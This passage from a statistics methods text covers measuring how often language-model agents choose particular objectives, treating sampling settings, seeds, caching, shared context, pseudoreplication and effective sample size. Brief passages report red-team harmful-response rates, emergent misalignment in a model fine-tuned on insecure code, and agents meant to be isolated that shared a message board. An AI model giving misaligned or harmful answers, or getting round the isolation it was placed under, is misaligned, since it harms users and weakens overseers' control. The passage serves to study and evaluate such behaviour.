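The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.1 8B, which both tested at temperature 1. Larsen found flips across five samples for 23.6% of requests, while Howard and colleagues found that only 3.2% of prompts refused under greedy decoding produced a non-refusal in ten samples. Part of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Larsen counted a change from refusal to partial compliance as a flip. Counting partial compliance as refusal instead reduced the flip rate, pooled over all models and temperatures, from 24.9% to 11.4%. The studies also used different prompts,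 and only Howard and colleagues applied truncation. A recurrence rate would depend just as much on how finely a researcher divides the objectives.

A harmful-response rate of about 1% can still matter if there are many runs. If each run of a prompt has probability q of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one in k independent runs is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

Joshi and colleagues calculate that if a prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe response on each run, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 16 runs is about 15%. For 100 runs it is 63%. If the response under greedy decoding is safe, the estimated risk from that test would be zero, however many times people later run the prompt.

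The formula needs care here because the rates Howard and colleagues report are averages over many prompts. The harmful samples could come from a few prompts that produce them often, and rerunning a typical prompt would then almost never produce one. Either way, a service that gave a million responses to a similar mix of prompts at the same settings would be expected to produce about 10,000 harmful ones.

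### What greedy decoding is good for

Greedy decoding is useful for debugging, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a recent change to the software around an agent broke anything. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy decoding where repeatability matters, but warn that it can produce repetitive text.

Greedy decoding also suits some paired comparisons, in which a researcher runs the same prompts with and without one change, such as a reworded instruction. However, it only shows whether the change affected which option wins. Rewording that lowers the probability of option A from 95% to 55% would have no visible effect, while rewording that lowers it from 51% to 49% would seem to reverse the agent's preference.

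Two models' scores can be paired by question without greedy decoding. Miller recommends pairing because both models tend to do badly on the same questions. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance of the difference between them by a third. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance.

Greedy decoding works best on tasks with one dominant answer. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions about images. Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than a standard deviation in 24 of 27 comparisons. On questions about charts, one small model scored 83% with greedy decoding and 76% with plain sampling at temperature 1. This makes sense if the most likely answer is usually right. If a model gives the right answer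 a probability of 80%, sampling gets it wrong a fifth of the time, while greedy decoding always chooses it.

Chen and colleagues also prove that greedy decoding gives the best expected accuracy when, roughly, the model is confident in its top answer and its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Sampling did better in only one comparison, with a model whose top answers were poorly calibrated.

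These results concern accuracy, which is not what a recurrence rate measures. Chen and colleagues distinguish questions about images, where a model is usually uncertain because it lacks evidence, from open-ended writing, where several continuations may be equally valid. Choosing an objective is more like open-ended writing, so an instance that writes an essay instead of a program has not made a mistake. A method that suppresses the essays removes variation that the researcher is trying to measure.

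Greedy decoding is therefore unsuitable for measuring how often an agent chooses an objective when it samples. It can show which objective the agent chooses at temperature zero, which is useful to know if people will use the agent at that setting. Even then, the result may not hold on a different server if the leading options are almost equally probable.

If a single token determines the objective and the service returns token probabilities, the researcher can measure the variation from those probabilities without running many instances. Miller recommends this for one-token answers. In the example with three openings, the probabilities would be 0.2 each for "Build", "Code" and "Script" and 0.4 for "Reflect". The first three add up to A's 60% share, even though the greedy run chose B. If an agent reasons before it chooses, the probabilities at one step are not enough, and the researcher still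 has to sample many runs.

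## What counts as an independent instance

The precision of a recurrence rate depends on how many independent runs the sample contains, and this can be far fewer than the number of transcripts. "Independent" can mean three different things here:

- Runs are isolated if no information passes between them. Researchers try to ensure this by giving every instance an empty memory and its own copy of the files.
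- Isolated runs are statistically independent, given the model and the prompt, if each uses fresh random draws. Someone who already knew the model's probabilities would then learn nothing about one run from the result of another.
- Runs are independent evidence for a wider claim only if they also differ in whatever the claim generalises about. A claim about open-ended prompts in general needs a variety of prompts, and a claim about language models in general needs a variety of models.

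The 100 instances in the running example can easily be run in isolation with fresh random draws, but they all share one prompt and one set of weights. If all 100 chose objective A, a researcher could be 95% confident that this model chooses A from this prompt more than 97% of the time, but would have only one observation to support a claim about language models in general.

### Copies that look like new runs

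Some common ways of collecting runs fail to isolate them or to give them fresh draws:

| How the runs were made | Isolated? | Fresh random draws? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests, different seeds | Yes | Yes |
| Separate requests, same seed | Yes | No |
| Stored reply from a response cache | No second run took place | No |
| One instance per launch of vLLM, default seed | Yes | No |
| Greedy reruns | Yes | No draws at all |
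| Several completions from one request | Yes | Usually |
| Ten answers written in one context | No | Yes |

*Predictable Outputs*, by the language model company Cohere, includes sample code that sends two requests for a random word with the seed set to 45. Both return "onomatopoeia". A researcher who sent the same request 100 times with that seed would find a recurrence rate of about 100%, whatever the word's real probability.

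Instances can also share a seed that the researcher never set. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current engine sets its global seed to 0 by default, so results stay consistent between launches even above temperature zero. This should be harmless within a single launch, because the random number generator moves on after each draw. But a script that starts vLLM, runs one instance and shuts down would begin from the same random state every time, and a team that repeated a 100-instance experiment in a new launch might mostly reproduce its first 100 runs. According to an earlier vLLM page, the older V0 engine set no seed, so every launch gave different results. A script that used to produce independent runs could therefore start producing copies after a software update.

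vLLM does not guarantee reproducible output by default, so two runs that share a seed may eventually diverge because of rounding. If the agent chose its objective before they diverged, the runs will still agree on it. Thinking Machines Lab's greedy completions shared their first 102 tokens, which is long enough for an agent to settle on an objective. Finding no identical transcripts is therefore weak evidence that the runs were sampled independently. The point where pairs of runs first differ is more informative. For one coding agent at temperature 1, the median pair first differed at the fifth token, so a large set of sampled runs that all share their first 50 tokens would be suspicious.

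A shared seed can also correlate runs of different prompts. For example, a single token might decide between A and B, with A having a probability of 0.55 under one prompt and 0.65 under another. If the software chooses A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below A's probability, and both runs use the same number, they disagree only when it falls between 0.55 and 0.65. They therefore agree 90% of the time, compared with about 52% for independent draws. This can help measure the effect of a prompt change, but a researcher who counts the runs as independent will overestimate how consistent the agent is.

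A response cache, unlike a prefix cache, stores complete replies and returns the stored reply when the same request arrives again. A cached reply looks like a new transcript even though the model did not run again, so researchers should turn response caching off.

Duplicate records cause the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models go to please users, reports that 39 of the 8,830 responses in its published data are exact copies. Removing them changed none of the reported statistics, but 39 copies in a sample of 100 would matter a great deal. Keough also found that 87 combinations of prompt, model and condition appeared five times each, probably because failed batches had been rerun. Each of these combinations had five times the normal weight in the averages.

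### Runs that share a context

Many services can return several completions from one request. The server processes the prompt once, then generates each completion without the others in its context. These completions are as independent as those from separate requests if the software makes separate random draws for each.

Asking for ten answers in one completion is very different from running ten separate completions, because the model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, measured the effect with simulated survey respondents. Two models answered for 2,000 real people from the European Social Survey, either one person per completion or ten, with the same profiles, questions and temperature.

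Robinson then compared the correlations between answers, such as those about income and trust, with the correlations in the human data. Generating ten people per completion instead of one increased the average error by 48 to 58% for Qwen3.8-27B and by 114 to 127% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the added error came from correlations that were too strong. The average strength of a correlation was 0.19 among real respondents, 0.36 for Llama with one person per completion, and 0.60 for Llama with ten. The error increased whether each request had its own seed or all requests shared one, so separate seeds do not compensate for generating people in a shared context.

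A second experiment showed that the earlier answers influenced the later ones. The model received completed health data for nine people and generated data for a tenth. In one version, the people with a higher body mass index also spent more time sitting. In the other, the same numbers were re-paired so that people with a higher body mass index spent less time sitting. Over many repetitions with Qwen, the correlation between the two measures among the newly generated people was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second.

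The answers to individual questions were distributed more like the human answers when the model wrote for ten people in one context. But a recurrence rate describes what a model does from a fresh start, which answers written together do not measure. They could agree too often because the model continues a pattern, or too rarely because it varies the items in a list. An agent asked to name ten objectives in one reply would probably name ten different ones, giving each a recurrence rate of 10%.

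In Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a model was asked for five estimates of the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Five different numbers drawn independently would be in ascending order only one time in 120. Jhang therefore treats the five estimates as parts of one answer and uses separate calls with no shared memory for each unit of the study.

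Isolation can also fail without the experimenter's knowledge. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were sharing a message board.

### Pseudoreplication

Even isolated runs with fresh draws can be poor evidence for a general claim. Ecologists call the mistake of overlooking this "pseudoreplication". *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a hypothetical study of how quickly maple leaves decompose at the bottom of a lake. A researcher fills sixteen mesh bags with leaves, then places eight at one spot in 1 metre of water and eight at one spot in 10 metres. A month later, the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

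This shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Treating the sixteen bags as sixteen pieces of evidence about depth is what Hurlbert calls pseudoreplication. More formally, it means testing for an effect using a measure of random variation that does not fit the hypothesis. Hurlbert found it in 48 of 101 ecological field studies that used statistical tests.

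Suppose a researcher wants to know whether mentioning free time in a prompt makes an agent more likely to write a program. The researcher runs one prompt that mentions free time and one that does not, 100 times each. If 80 instances of the first and 40 of the second choose to write a program, the two prompts almost certainly have different effects. But the mention of free time may not be the reason, since any other difference in wording could have caused the gap. To test the general claim, the researcher needs several prompts of each kind rather than more instances of these two.

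Hurlbert also warns about events that affect all the replicates of one treatment. In one example, a researcher adds the insecticide DDT to four aquaria at one end of a bench and keeps four untreated ones at the other. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the untreated tanks, and the researcher wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. A team could make a similar mistake by running all instances of one prompt on Monday and all those of another on Tuesday, if the provider updates the model in between. Alternating the two prompts would spread the effect of an update across both.

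### The effective number of runs

Running the same prompt more times does not correct the error that comes from testing only one prompt. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of choosing A on half of all reasonable open-ended prompts and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. A researcher who picks one prompt and runs it 200 times will get a result close to 80% or 40%. Either result is off by about 20 percentage points as an estimate for prompts in general.

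The calculation uses two variances. The between-prompt variance measures how much the prompts' own rates differ. Both rates are 0.2 from the average, so this variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-prompt variance measures how much runs of the same prompt differ. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first kind of prompt and 0.24 for the second. The within-prompt variance is the average of these, 0.20.

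The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups of runs, which in this case are prompts:

ρ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision as the correlated runs at hand. For N runs of one prompt, it is:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For several prompts with N runs each, the result is multiplied by the number of prompts. The denominator, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the average. It applies to any grouping, and for groups with an average of m members it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

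With 200 runs of one prompt, the design effect is 1 + 199/6 = 34.2, so the runs are worth about 6 independent ones. With 20 prompts run 10 times each, it is 1 + 9/6 = 2.5, and the same total of 200 runs is worth 80. The last column of this table gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all prompts:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Effective number of runs | Standard error |
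|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 22 points |
| 1 | 200 | 5.9 | 20 points |
| 5 | 40 | 27 | 9.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Going from 20 to 200 runs of one prompt barely helps, because the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 6 here. Running 200 prompts once each gives the most precise average but can't show how consistent the agent is on any one prompt. Running, say, 20 prompts 10 times each is a reasonable compromise.

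If 200 runs use the same prompt, they are 200 independent draws for estimating how often the agent chooses A from that prompt, with a standard error of about 3 points. For estimates about prompts in general, the same runs are equivalent to only 6 independent runs.

The runs are correlated because the researcher does not know in advance which kind of prompt they have picked, not because the runs are linked. If the first run chooses A, the prompt is more likely to be the kind that favours A, so the chance that the second run chooses A rises from 60% to 67%. If the first run chooses something else, the chance falls to 50%. The difference between 67% and 50% is about 1/6, which is the intraclass correlation. If the researcher already knows how often the prompt produces A, the first run's result does not change the chance that the second run chooses A.

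A researcher with only one prompt has no data on how prompts differ, so they cannot estimate the formula's ρ and have to borrow a value from another study. The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the kind the claim is about. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) quotes earlier work in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. More samples from the eight selected questions would have made the 20% estimate more precise but would not have moved it closer to 6%.

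### Why low temperature raises the correlation

The intraclass correlation depends on the sampling settings as well as on the prompts. Lowering the temperature makes runs of the same prompt more alike and usually pushes the rates of different prompts further apart. In the example with two kinds of prompt, if a single token decides between A and one alternative, the temperature formula gives these results:

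| Temperature | Rate of A for the two kinds of prompt | Intraclass correlation | Worth of ten runs of one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% and 40% | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 94% and 31% | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% and 12% | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 1 | 1 |

Under greedy decoding, ignoring rounding, all the variation is between prompts, so ten runs of a prompt give no more information than one. A team that lowers the temperature to get more consistent results therefore reduces the information each repeated run adds.

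*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action, and recorded which one the model chose. Most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature zero, or 6,750 runs per model. The median intraclass correlation was 0.985, so those runs carried only slightly more information than 225 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues therefore averaged the repeated runs and treated each scenario as one unit. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

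### Correlations in sampled runs

Repeated runs can also be highly correlated above temperature zero. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, under three versions of the instructions, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

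On the main set of items, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and instructions. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model whose judgments were least correlated under the standard instructions, the formula gives an effective number of 1.89 for 20 judgments, compared with 1.81 for ten. The correlation was not clearly related to model size.

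Zhang and Martinez used a standard statistical method that assumes independent judgments to estimate how often each model accepted a wrong answer. The method's 95% intervals missed the true rate, based on human labels, in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. A version of the method that allowed for correlation between judgments produced much wider intervals, which contained the true rate in 19 of the 21 combinations on the main question set.

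When a language model judge sorts transcripts by objective, asking it ten times about one transcript averages out its random inconsistency, but if it tends to misread that transcript, all ten answers will probably share the error. Having people check a sample of transcripts would reveal more than extra votes from the same judge.

The correlation was much lower in Keough's Gemini audit, which tested eight versions of Gemini on 350 prompts under three sets of instructions. Keough used one of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, as the main judge of how sycophantic each response was. The intraclass correlation by prompt was 0.171, almost the same as in the worked example. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 responses gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough had originally treated the responses as independent and acknowledges that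 the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between generations of Gemini remained clear in a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

The two correlations are not directly comparable. Zhang and Martinez repeated the same request to the same model, so only the random draws differed. In Keough's data, responses to the same prompt came from different models and instructions, which adds variation within each prompt and lowers the correlation. The tasks also differed. A researcher planning an experiment should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot with the same model, settings and kind of prompt.

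### Deciding what to count

A rate can also mislead if the numerator and the denominator count different things. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds an example in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was worse than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1, so it scored 1,640 responses.

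Four out of 328 prompts is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response would matter more to users, who receive individual responses, but the model card does not give enough information to calculate it. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were affected, which suggests that harmful responses were concentrated in a few prompts.

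An open-ended experiment can have the same ambiguity. If 20 prompts each have ten runs, "objective C appeared in 30% of cases" could mean that six prompts produced C at least once, or that 60 of the 200 runs did. If each of those six prompts produced C only once, C's rate per run would be 3%.

Prompts may also be correlated. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and Kaur calculates that if each template has 25 variations with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Twenty rewordings of "Do what you want." would therefore provide less evidence about open-ended prompts in general than 20 independently written prompts.

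Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests in which an expert tries to provoke harmful behaviour. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different operator or seed and must carry nothing over from the first. Similarly, an agent that revises its objective 100 times during one long run is still one instance.

Clustering is especially misleading when an objective never appears in the observed runs. Suppose one prompt in ten leads the agent to choose objective C in half its runs, and the other nine never do, so C's average rate is 5%. A researcher who runs one randomly chosen prompt 200 times has a 90% chance of never seeing C. With 20 prompts run ten times each, the chance is about 12%, and with 200 prompts run once each, it is less than 0.01%. Using the effective number of runs in place of the actual number in an exact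 formula for rare events gives only a rough answer. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the differences between prompts directly and is also the basis of Zhang and Martinez's corrected method.

### Training runs and models

The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If a developer claims that a training method produces agents that like to write programs, the relevant unit is the trained model. The developer would need to repeat the training several times, because a thousand instances of one trained model cannot show how much the result depends on chance during training.

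Nadaf's experiment with fine-tuned models has several of these levels. In one condition, models trained on narrow bad advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 27.7% of 2,100 responses, pooled over three seeds. Nadaf treats each question as the unit of analysis because responses to the same question are correlated. The 95% interval runs from 21.3 to 34.6%, about as wide as 175 independent responses would give. If all 2,100 responses had been independent, the interval would have been about 26 to 30%. Nadaf acknowledges that even the wider interval applies only to the one base model in the study.

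Claims about language models in general need a sample of models, but models with different names may not be independent. Two of the 20 models in GYROval, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical sets of answers to all 214 scenarios for which they returned usable results, so Didenko and colleagues count them as one. Less obvious overlap is probably common, since models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Eight versions of Gemini, for instance, are weaker evidence about language models in general than eight models from different companies.

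Small samples of models also make statistical tests less reliable. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that common corrections for clustering need about 50 groups. They note that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time may do so 8 to 12% of the time. Few experiments on self-chosen goals include even 11 models, so most can support precise claims about particular models but only tentative ones about models in general.

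## Separating the model's disposition from the settings

Even a claim about one model is a claim about that model at particular settings. The first team's 60% for objective A and the second team's 97% could both be correct, so a researcher who wants to know what the model itself contributes must first decide which rate to estimate.

### The reference settings

The natural measure of a model's disposition towards an objective is the objective's recurrence rate at temperature 1 with no truncation, because the software then draws from the probabilities exactly as the model computes them. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models imitate random processes, calls temperature 1 a natural default for this reason. A model has a disposition towards an objective if the objective recurs often at these settings, under many prompts that mean the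 same thing.

One objection is that deployed systems often use other settings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models at each provider's default settings. They argue that the defaults reflect how people use the models, and that setting them all to the same temperature would create a false equivalence because temperature affects models differently.

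The two choices serve different purposes. If a company runs the example agent at temperature 0.7, followed by a top-p of 0.9, A will appear in 73% of instances, B in 27%, and C in none. Those percentages are right for predicting what the company's customers will see, but they hide the model's tendency to choose C, which it does 10% of the time at the reference settings. Comparing models at their default settings also makes it hard to tell why they differ. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found between models include the effects of different defaults.

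In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compares temperature to a dose. A result applies to the temperature that produced it, and only testing a range of temperatures shows how the effect changes. If a provider does not allow the reference settings, a researcher can measure the rate at the provider's settings, but that rate describes the model as the provider runs it.

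### A design in five steps

The following design would test whether the example agent has a disposition towards A. The run counts are only illustrative.

| Step | Runs | Result that would count against a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference settings, a fresh seed for each run | 100 | A is no more common than its rivals |
| 2. Ten wordings of the prompt | 20 of each | A loses its lead under wordings that mean the same thing |
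| 3. Temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 | 100 at each | A leads at 0.5 but not at 1 or above |
| 4. Top-p of 0.9 switched on | 100 | A leads only when truncation is on |
| 5. Another day and another server | 100 on each | A's rate changes by more than chance would explain |

Each wording in the second step needs several runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of benchmark questions, uses one run per version, so it can't separate the effect of wording from run-to-run noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that measures the noise with ten seeds on one wording and the effect of wording with 30 wordings at temperature zero. But decoding at temperature zero exaggerates small shifts, so running all the wordings at temperature 1 is better.

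The new wordings must also leave the task unchanged. Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions with several versions of the instructions. Four made little difference, but a fifth left out the request to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the software cut them off. If Messing had counted the cut-off answers as wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. In the running example, "Do what you want with these files" would be a bad rewording of "Do what you want" because it points towards the catalogue.

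Even a small formatting instruction can make outputs repeat. Haase and colleagues asked models for uses of a plastic bottle, and one version of the prompt told them not to use titles or colons. The instruction was meant only to change the layout, but the models converged on the same phrasings, and over 100 ideas were exact duplicates of common ones such as building a miniature greenhouse.

Steps 3 and 4 show how much of a rate measured at other settings comes from those settings. They cannot overturn a high rate at the reference settings. If the second team found A in 97 of 100 instances at temperature 0.2 but in only 60 at temperature 1, it could still claim that the model favours A, but not that it nearly always chooses A. The sweep may also show that the model favours B at low temperature, as happens when A has several possible openings and B has only one. That would not count against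 a disposition towards A at the reference settings, but it would matter to anyone who deploys the agent at low temperature.

The last step guards against changes that the researcher can't see. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, and compared the distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.23 between the same model served by two companies, and 0.46 between two different models. In ten of the 34 comparisons between companies, the two versions were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. One of the companies might have compressed the weights or used an older version. A rate measured through one company may therefore not hold for the same model served by another.

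To detect changes over time, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for repeating the same query, recommends testing whether the early half of the runs differs from the late half. If A appeared in 62 of the first 100 runs and 45 of the next 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the researcher should look for a change in the service before averaging the two halves.

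### Reading the probabilities directly

Token probabilities can replace sampling for single tokens and for short answers of several tokens. Abaskohi and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer from Llama-3.2-1B, and the resulting distribution closely matched the answers the model gave over many calls. If a researcher can list every string that expresses a given objective, the probabilities of those strings add up to the objective's recurrence rate at temperature 1, with no sampling error.

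Calculating the probability of an objective from token probabilities fails for long agent runs because nobody can list all the texts that lead to that objective. If a run had only 100 points at which two tokens were plausible, it could take 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Many of those paths would also include tool results, which depend on files and web pages and whose probabilities the model's output doesn't provide. The objective may also be clear only from the whole transcript, in which case no single token's probability would measure it.

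Combining the two methods can help when an agent reasons briefly and then names its choice. The researcher samples the reasoning, reads A's probability at the point of choice in each run, and averages those probabilities instead of counting choices. For the agent that first writes one of two equally likely thoughts and then chooses A with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the thought, counting A in 100 runs gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities lowers the standard error to 3 points because it removes the randomness of the final draw.

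### Arbitrary answers that recur

An objective could pass all five steps and still be just a habitual answer. In Bruckner's data, the most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of the responses at temperature 1, even though most of the questions asked for something random. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

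*Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a summary of the same data for another Qwen model, lists 42 in 22 of 24 answers to that question. That 92% recurrence rate is well above the example agent's 60% for writing a program, but nobody would conclude that the model has the objective of saying 42. The model also called heads in 21 of 25 coin flips. When asked for its favourite number instead of a random one, it said 7 in 19 of 27 answers, so asking a model what it likes may only reveal another habit.

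Stored replies could have produced the same pattern, so Bruckner checked the response times, since a stored reply should arrive almost instantly. Of 2,040 sets of runs in which every answer was the same, only 14 had unusually short response times, and even those were long enough for the model to have run.

Models differ greatly in how evenly they choose when told to pick at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per item at temperature 1. They scored the results with an index that is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if the model always makes the same choice. On English text items, the average ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5. For a choice between two options, 0.11 corresponds to a split of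 more than 98 to 2, and 0.78 to a split of about 77 to 23.

Abaskohi and colleagues found a similarly wide range with 448 problems that each required a draw from a known random process. They took 100 answers per problem and tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from that process. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed on 33% of problems, GPT-5.4 on 15%, and the weakest models on about 3%. When Nemotron was run at temperature 0.1 on most of the same problems, its score dropped to 5%. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments. They found so little variation between repeated answers that they asked the models to write out a distribution of responses instead.

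A recurrence rate therefore needs a comparison from the same model. For example, experimenters can tell the agent to pick at random between writing a program, writing an essay and cataloguing the files. If it still picks the program 60% of the time, as it did when choosing freely, its free choice may reflect a habit of favouring that option. If it picks the program only a third of the time, habit is a less likely explanation.

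Changing the wording or the language exposes some habits but not all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly called tails when Zheng and colleagues asked in English, Chinese or Spanish, but heads when they asked in French. The Qwen model, by contrast, also gave 42 in all 26 of its Chinese answers. A disposition must therefore be stable across prompts, but stability alone doesn't distinguish it from a habit.

What the agent does after it has chosen is better evidence. A one-word answer leads to no further actions, while a goal should affect later ones, especially when something gets in the way. Suppose the agent starts to write a program, but the researcher has made the folder read-only. An agent with the goal of producing a working program might try another folder or put the code in its final message. If it switches to an essay at the first error, "write a program" was probably just its most likely first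 action.

Persistence also needs a comparison group, because developers train agents to finish what they start. The researcher could assign the program to a second group of agents and block them in the same way. If both groups persist equally, the persistence may come from general training to complete tasks rather than a special attachment to programs. The researcher could also introduce the obstacle before the agent chooses, for example by stating in the prompt that no code can run. If the agent still writes a program and traces its output by hand, it is pursuing the same goal by different means, which is hard to explain as a habitual phrase.

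### How much of the variation comes from the model

Some studies run several models on several prompts many times and divide the total variance among these factors. Haase and colleagues collected 100 responses from each of their 12 models to each of ten prompts about the plastic bottle, then scored the originality of the ideas and counted them:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
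|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

The shares depend heavily on what the researchers measure, even with the same responses, and they also depend on which prompts the researchers choose. The 36% for originality came mostly from prompts designed to change the result, such as one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Small changes in phrasing, word order or spelling had no significant effect on originality, and this finding is more relevant to testing a disposition. Haase and colleagues point out that the share for repeated runs may also include the effects of changes in server load or model version.

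Żatuchin's work on how models recommend brands shows the same dependence. He measured reliability as the share of the variance between averages that reflects real differences rather than run-to-run noise. With five runs each, the reliability of the number of brands named was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. Different questions produce such different answers that a few runs are enough to tell them apart, while versions of one question produce such similar answers that most of the variation between their averages is noise. A low value across rewordings of an open-ended prompt is a good sign, because it suggests that the wording hardly matters.

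Żatuchin's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the corrected version withdraws them because they came from synthetic data. It instead takes the number from a pilot. To reach a reliability of 0.8, each prompt needs this many runs:

n = 4 × (variance between runs of one prompt) / (variance between prompts)

In the earlier example of two kinds of prompt, with rates of 80% and 40%, these variances were 0.20 and 0.04, so each prompt would need 20 runs.

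More runs do not always add much precision. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, with five runs for each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either always passed or always failed. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts based on 6,075 survey responses, where about 96% of the variance was between responses and very little was between three repeats of the same request.

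Open-ended choices may be different. With variances of 0.20 and 0.04, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 59%. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their result applies to temperature 0.3, and that runs would vary more at higher temperatures. They give a formula for the best number of runs per problem, which works for prompts as well:

R = √( (variance between runs / variance between prompts) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a run) )

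If writing and checking a new prompt takes as many resources as 20 runs, the example gives √(5 × 20), or 10 runs per prompt. A pilot with two or three runs per prompt is enough to roughly estimate the two variances.

The scoring method can also account for a large share of the variance. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages, which a small language model had scored as positive, neutral or negative. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance, the provider for 1.6%, the brand for 1.5% and the prompt for 1.1%. The remaining 69.3% included interactions between these factors and run-to-run noise. Without the English answers, the share for language fell to 5.1%. The scoring model had labelled 36% of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7% of the others,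 and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training. It is unclear from the data whether the English answers were really more negative or the scoring model treated them differently.

### The judge is another noisy instance

A language model judge that sorts transcripts by objective has its own prompt and sampling settings, and the choice of judge can affect the results more than anything else in the experiment. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses from four other models, using several versions of the judging instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from the instructions affecting the judges differently. The wording of the instructions on its own and repeated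 runs each contributed less than 0.5%. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

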